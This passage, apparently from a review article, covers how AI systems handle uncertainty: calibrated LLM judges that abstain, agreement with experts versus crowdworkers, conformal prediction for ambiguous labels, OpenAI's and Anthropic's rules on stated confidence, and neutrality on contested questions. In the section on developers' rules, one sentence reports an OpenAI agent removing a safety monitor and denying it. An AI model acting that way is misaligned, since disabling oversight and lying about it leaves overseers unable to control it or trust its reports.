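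With a threshold $\lambda$ chosen this way, Jung and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{judge agrees with the human label} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration data. In their tests $\delta$ was 0.1, so the method should meet the target in at least 90% of repetitions. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration data. The cascade used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4.

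| Method | Summaries judged | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Chatbot answers judged | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, fitted threshold without the upper limit | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The guarantee held, but the system left more than a third of the comparisons undecided. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair of chatbot answers, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

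On one benchmark, simulating annotators improved GPT-4's calibration mostly by averaging over different prompts, not by imitating people's preferences. The method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095, but the error still fell to 0.113 when the researchers gave the example decisions random labels. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison, and it judged 63.2% of the chatbot answers. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and judged 60.9%.

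The proof assumes that the calibration data and the new comparisons come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time. This doesn't show what would happen if the people judging the answers changed.

### Agreement with which people?

The guarantee also depends on what counts as the human label. Jung and colleagues use the majority label where they have several annotations, but their chatbot data has only one person's label per comparison. Suppose every comparison divides people 60–40 and the judge always picks the majority's choice. It will agree with the majority label of a large panel every time, but with a random person only 60% of the time. No judge could reach an 85% target against individual labels here. So a system calibrated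 to individual labels will abstain on split cases that it could decide if it were calibrated to the majority label.

To check whether their system abstained where people disagreed, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison. The share of people who chose the majority answer averaged 90.2% on comparisons the system judged and 81.5% on those where it abstained. This gap is larger than it looks, because if people chose at random, that share would still average 75% with three people and 69% with five.

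*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also reports that the judge matched the annotators' most common label more closely when more of them agreed. All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

An automated judge's measured agreement with humans can also depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Increasing model size 64-fold from the smallest model tested greatly improved agreement with the experts but hardly affected agreement with the crowdworkers.

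Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. Narayanan found that the experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended on the news article and showed no significant difference between systems. The cause is unclear, partly because the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating and the crowdworkers did not. Whatever the cause, a threshold fitted to one group can't guarantee agreement with the other.

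High agreement with a majority label does not show that an automated judge is better than a person on disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways in which this comparison can mislead. The median of several ratings is more stable than one person's rating, so a judge compared with the median has an easier target than people compared with each other. Selecting the items on which these people disagreed also guarantees low agreement among them, whereas the judge's ratings play no part in the selection.

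He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by checking how well each person's ratings matched the median of the others'. They tested automated judges of code summaries, commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of a change) and code readability. Overall, the best judge from each original study agreed with the median less than a person did. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people at judging content, but a person whose ratings were not used to select those summaries showed the same apparent advantage. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which did not consistently improve on the older judges.

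### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A model that is uncertain can also give several answers instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction chooses a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier. The developer runs the classifier on a set of calibration cases and records the probability it gives to the correct answer in each. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of these probabilities. If that is 0.15, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that it could equally well have been one of them.

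If the "correct" answers are majority labels, the guarantee covers only those labels. For the comment that splits readers 60–40, a set containing only "toxic" includes the majority label but leaves out the view of 40% of readers. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this gap on 1,949 cases of skin disease, with 419 possible conditions. For each case, dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered plausible. The researchers converted the rankings into weights, so that a first choice counts twice as much as a second and three times as much as a third. A single ranking of three conditions gives weights of about 55%, 27% and 18%.

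Sets calibrated to include the top condition in 73% of cases covered only 62% of the dermatologists' total weight. In some cases the sets left out serious conditions that the dermatologists had listed, such as melanoma.

Monte Carlo conformal prediction addresses this by drawing calibration labels at random according to these weights. With ten labels per case, the sets covered the intended 73% of the weight, but their average size rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. A doctor would have to consider almost two more conditions per patient on average.

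The usual guarantee still holds when one label is sampled at random for each case. Sampling several labels per case makes the results vary less, but the repeated cases are no longer exchangeable with a new one, and Stutz and colleagues can prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$. For a 73% target, $\alpha$ is 0.27, so the proof guarantees 46%, although the measured coverage was close to 73%. A version that sets aside part of the calibration data has nearly the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a different statistical measure of evidence to the same problem.

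The coverage is an average over all cases, so it may be much lower for the most ambiguous ones. The size of a set also doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. A list of five conditions may mean that dermatologists would disagree about the patient, or that the classifier was trained on few similar cases.

### Different destinations for different uncertainties

Some newer systems try to identify the source of the uncertainty before deciding what to do. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) has a language model write a question about what is unclear. If answering that question requires more documents, the system retrieves them; otherwise, it asks the user for clarification. The model makes this choice twice. If the two choices differ, the system looks at possible answers to the question, because a single definite answer suggests a missing fact rather than an ambiguous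 request.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, study unclear medical questions, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" from someone who hasn't mentioned their age or other conditions. They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to detect such questions before the model answers, so that the system can ask for the missing details. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5% over the baselines across four models. But a language model wrote the vague questions by rewriting clear ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize that model's style.

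Liu and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric, although the user's reply can remove it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* criticizes earlier work for the same usage. It also describes how to choose the most useful clarifying question $q$, by calculating how much the user's reply $a$ would reduce the entropy of the answer $Y$ on average:

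$$\text{gain}(q) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, q, a)\bigr].$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to the ibuprofen question, asking about kidney disease gains 1 bit of information if the reply would settle it, and 0 if the reply would leave the probabilities at 50–50. For a clear comment that offends 60% of readers, asking its author to clarify may gain nothing.

Doctors also seem to want different responses to different kinds of uncertainty. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs and refer uncertain cases to a person. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options, and 15.3% wanted the system to make no recommendation. When the system had seen too few similar patients, the share who wanted no recommendation rose to 46.9%. LaRocco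 and colleagues argue that a recommendation without a sound basis is dangerous because doctors tend to defer to it. The clinicians were judging imagined cases, so the survey doesn't show which approach would lead to better prescriptions.

| Design | The model lacks knowledge | The question is unclear | Several answers are defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do not Abstain!* | Retrieve documents | Ask the user | – |
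| Liu and colleagues | – | Ask the user | – |
| LaRocco and colleagues | Refer to a doctor without a recommendation | – | Show a doctor the options |
| *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing* | Refer to a person or reject | – | Report the ambiguity |

The last design in the table shows how difficult it is to separate ambiguous faces from unfamiliar images. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* uses disagreement among five networks to detect unfamiliar images of faces, which it sends to a person. If the networks agree but each spreads its probability over several emotions, the system reports the face as ambiguous. In a test that mixed ordinary faces with blurred or otherwise damaged images, the researchers set the system to reject 70% of the damaged ones. It then kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces, compared with 9.8% when it used a single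 confidence score.

That is 1.8 times as many, but the system still rejected 82% of the faces it should have reported as ambiguous. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of these faces, though it would also have discarded more of the clear ones. The networks disagree more about faces that people disagree about, so the system often wrongly rejects them as unfamiliar. If the only goal is to avoid errors, the paper finds that ordinary confidence works slightly better and takes less computation.

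Cases that divide people can also be sent to a panel, but the panel's value depends on whether its members only vote or also discuss the case. If a few random readers vote, their majority may not match the population's, so an accurate forecast of the split is a better guide to public opinion. If the members discuss the case, as the doctors did with the retinal images, they may correct each other's mistakes or agree on how to apply a rule, which a forecast of their first reactions can't do.

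## Developers' rules and reader studies: what a model should say about its confidence

Software can compare a confidence score with a threshold even if nobody has decided what the score means. A chatbot usually gives its user a sentence instead of a score, and the sentence can explain the reason for the doubt. Suppose one user asks when the first cinema in a small Norwegian town opened, and another asks whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. A model might give its preferred answer a 50% probability in both cases, but it should explain the 50% differently. The table shows two possible answers to each question, with invented dates.

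| Question | Answer that reports ignorance | Answer that reports disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| When did the cinema open? | "I don't know. Before 1920 is my guess, but the local archive should have the date." | "The sources conflict. A town history gives 1908, and a newspaper of the time gives 1911." |
| Should the law let doctors help patients die? | "I don't know enough about this to answer." | "Informed people disagree. Some care most about a patient's right to decide, others about the risk that patients will feel pressured. More facts would settle only part of this." |

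If the model has never learned the date, the first answer about the cinema is right and the second is a fabrication. The answer that reports ignorance is misleading for the moral question, because it suggests that someone better informed could look up the solution.

Some answers need to report both human disagreement and the model's own uncertainty. A model may have good evidence that people in the user's country disagree about assisted dying but no evidence about which side is larger. It could say, "People in your country are divided on this, but I don't know which side is larger."

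### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

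Two of the principles summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) matter here. A model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. It should also approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The first principle fits the cinema example and the second fits the assisted dying example, so to that extent OpenAI treats ignorance and disagreement separately. But "uncertain" could describe a model that has no date for the cinema or one that has two conflicting dates.

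The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from execution mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose. Uncertainty there clearly meant the chance that the model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version puts these mistakes and misaligned goals into a single category of failures that originate with the model.

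Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage in which OpenAI objects to models that privately decide what a person "really" wants or what future society should choose. OpenAI says such a model is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. The passage limits what a model may do with its opinions, but it doesn't require the model to agree with the majority.

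Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and says that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts. On contested topics, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

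Anthropic therefore separates the state of the evidence from the state of opinion. But its constitution groups disputes about values with disputes about ambiguous evidence, and these call for different answers. Whether assisted dying laws lead patients to feel pressured is partly an empirical question, so a model could give a probability that they do and list the studies that would change it. Another study wouldn't settle how much weight such pressure should have against a patient's right to decide, because that is a question of values.

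Neither document shows how models actually behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Stated confidence and commitment

A model can't easily follow a rule to be truthful about its uncertainty if the confidence it states measures something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind in two steps. First, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten labels. Later, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or abstained, which replaced the answer with "I don't know".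 The model wasn't told during the first step that this choice would follow.

Kumaran then compared how well the models' stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model would abstain. The correctness score is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The abstention score is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it abandons. Guessing would score 0.5 on either. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and format, the abstention score was 0.16 higher on average than the correctness score. The models' token probabilities, by contrast, predicted both about equally well.

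This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for half of its answers and 60% for the rest, and abstains whenever it has given 60%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with a score of 1. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, its confidence scores only 0.55 for predicting correctness. The two scores differ this much even though the model decides whether to abstain using only a weak estimate of correctness.

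To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities, and tested whether the remainder still predicted anything. He then did the reverse. The table gives median scores for four models that answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. The stated confidence is the version with labels.

| Signal | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
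|---|---|---|
| What remains of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| What remains of token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that was independent of the token probabilities did not predict whether the answer was right, but it did help predict whether the model would stand by it. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it with a score of 0.94, but predicted correctness with a score of only about 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

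Stated confidence can predict correctness better than token probability does. It did so for reasoning models in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two, although the four models tested showed a similar gap between abstention and correctness. One likely reason is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, so the probability of the final answer captures little of it. The subtraction test is therefore less convincing for these models, since it uses token probability to measure the evidence for an answer.

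Models also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points, in every combination of model and test under the standard prompt. But a stated 60% may partly express the model's willingness to commit to its answer, which differs from both the chance that the answer is right and the share of human votes for it. All the questions had correct answers, so the experiment can't show what a stated confidence means on a moral question.

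### What models mean by "likely"

Models often express confidence in words, and readers have their own idea of what those words mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines older psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, people put "impossible" at 0, "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99.

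Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases when answering questions about mathematics, science and medicine, then converted the phrases into numbers with the human table. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's phrases scored 5.6 percentage points higher than semantic entropy on the same kind of ranking score that Kumaran used, but on a set of school mathematics problems they did worse than guessing.

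Duan and colleagues then worked out what each phrase means when a particular model uses it. For each phrase, they chose the value $c$ that gave the lowest log loss when used as the probability that an answer with that phrase is right. If a model writes "possible" in 100 answers and 85 of them are right, the average loss is lowest at $c = 0.85$. They also kept the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are too rare to give a reliable estimate. With these values, the phrases predicted errors about as well as methods that sample many answers, but required only one answer.

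The fitted values differed substantially from the human ones. Models often used words like "possible" for answers they were much surer of than a human reader would assume. The paper's title points to the opposite problem with "very likely", so a reader can't correct for the mismatch by trusting every phrase a little more or a little less. The prompts gave the models the list of phrases, so the models may use these words differently in ordinary conversation.

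This method defines each phrase in terms of accuracy, so it doesn't apply when the phrase describes a vote, as in "Most readers would probably call this comment toxic".

Answers that report both kinds of uncertainty are also hard to summarize in a single number. When an answer contains several confidence phrases, Duan and colleagues average their numerical values, because a 1995 study found that listeners tend to do the same. Suppose a model writes that it is definite that people disagree about assisted dying, but a toss-up which side is larger. The values for "definite" (0.99) and "toss-up" (0.50) average to about 0.75, which describes neither claim. Readers may not average phrases that concern different things, but a program that extracts a single number from the answer will still combine them.

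### How readers respond

Very few studies have tested how readers respond when a system reports disagreement and ignorance separately. The closest is probably a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

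Readers may respond more to a system that says it is unsure than to one that says the question is unclear. But a significant effect for one phrase and a nonsignificant effect for the other don't prove that the effects differ. Readers also can't learn from "It's not clear" that people disagree, let alone why.

LaRocco and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty, but their survey of clinicians measured only what doctors say they want. To find out what readers do, researchers could randomly assign them answers like those about the cinema and assisted dying, and record whether they look for more information, change their minds or accept the answer. If readers were told that informed people disagree about a question but still looked for the one correct answer, the wording would have failed.

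### Whether a model should state its own view

The first argument for reticence is that many people use the same model. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI systems to become the main source of information about politics, and cites research showing that they already influence people's political views. A popular chatbot may repeat one opinion in millions of private conversations, whereas a columnist competes with other columnists. Public opinion could also become weaker evidence, because people who take their views from the same model will make the same mistakes.

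A model's apparent view on a moral question may also be an accident of its training, because preference training can turn a 60–40 split among annotators into an answer the model gives nearly every time. Users may then mistake a narrow majority's preference, stated with great confidence, for a considered judgment.

However, a model that keeps its opinion to itself can still be biased. Stray points out that it is easy to deceive people using only true facts. A model that favors assisted dying could present three strong arguments for it and three weak ones against, without stating a view. If it stated its view, readers could at least allow for the bias. When a dispute depends partly on evidence, withholding an opinion also deprives readers of an assessment that might be better informed than most people's.

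Stray proposes a test for neutral answers called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with its conclusions, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. The size of each side doesn't matter, so the test applies the same way to a question that splits the public 90–10 as to one that splits it 60–40.

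Taken strictly, the test can reject the answer that more people on both sides approve of. If 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents approve of one answer, and 40% of each side approve of another, only the second meets the requirement of equal approval. Somebody also has to decide which topics count as controversial. Otherwise, the test would require an answer about the shape of the Earth that flat-Earthers find as fair as everyone else does.

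Both developers allow some expression of opinion. OpenAI lets users ask for a particular perspective, but a model that writes the best case for assisted dying on request hasn't stated its own view. Anthropic lets Claude acknowledge that it has an opinion but decline to share it, even when a user asks directly. Either model can still tell the user which parts of the dispute depend on evidence and how confident it is about those, then describe the disagreement over values without taking a side.
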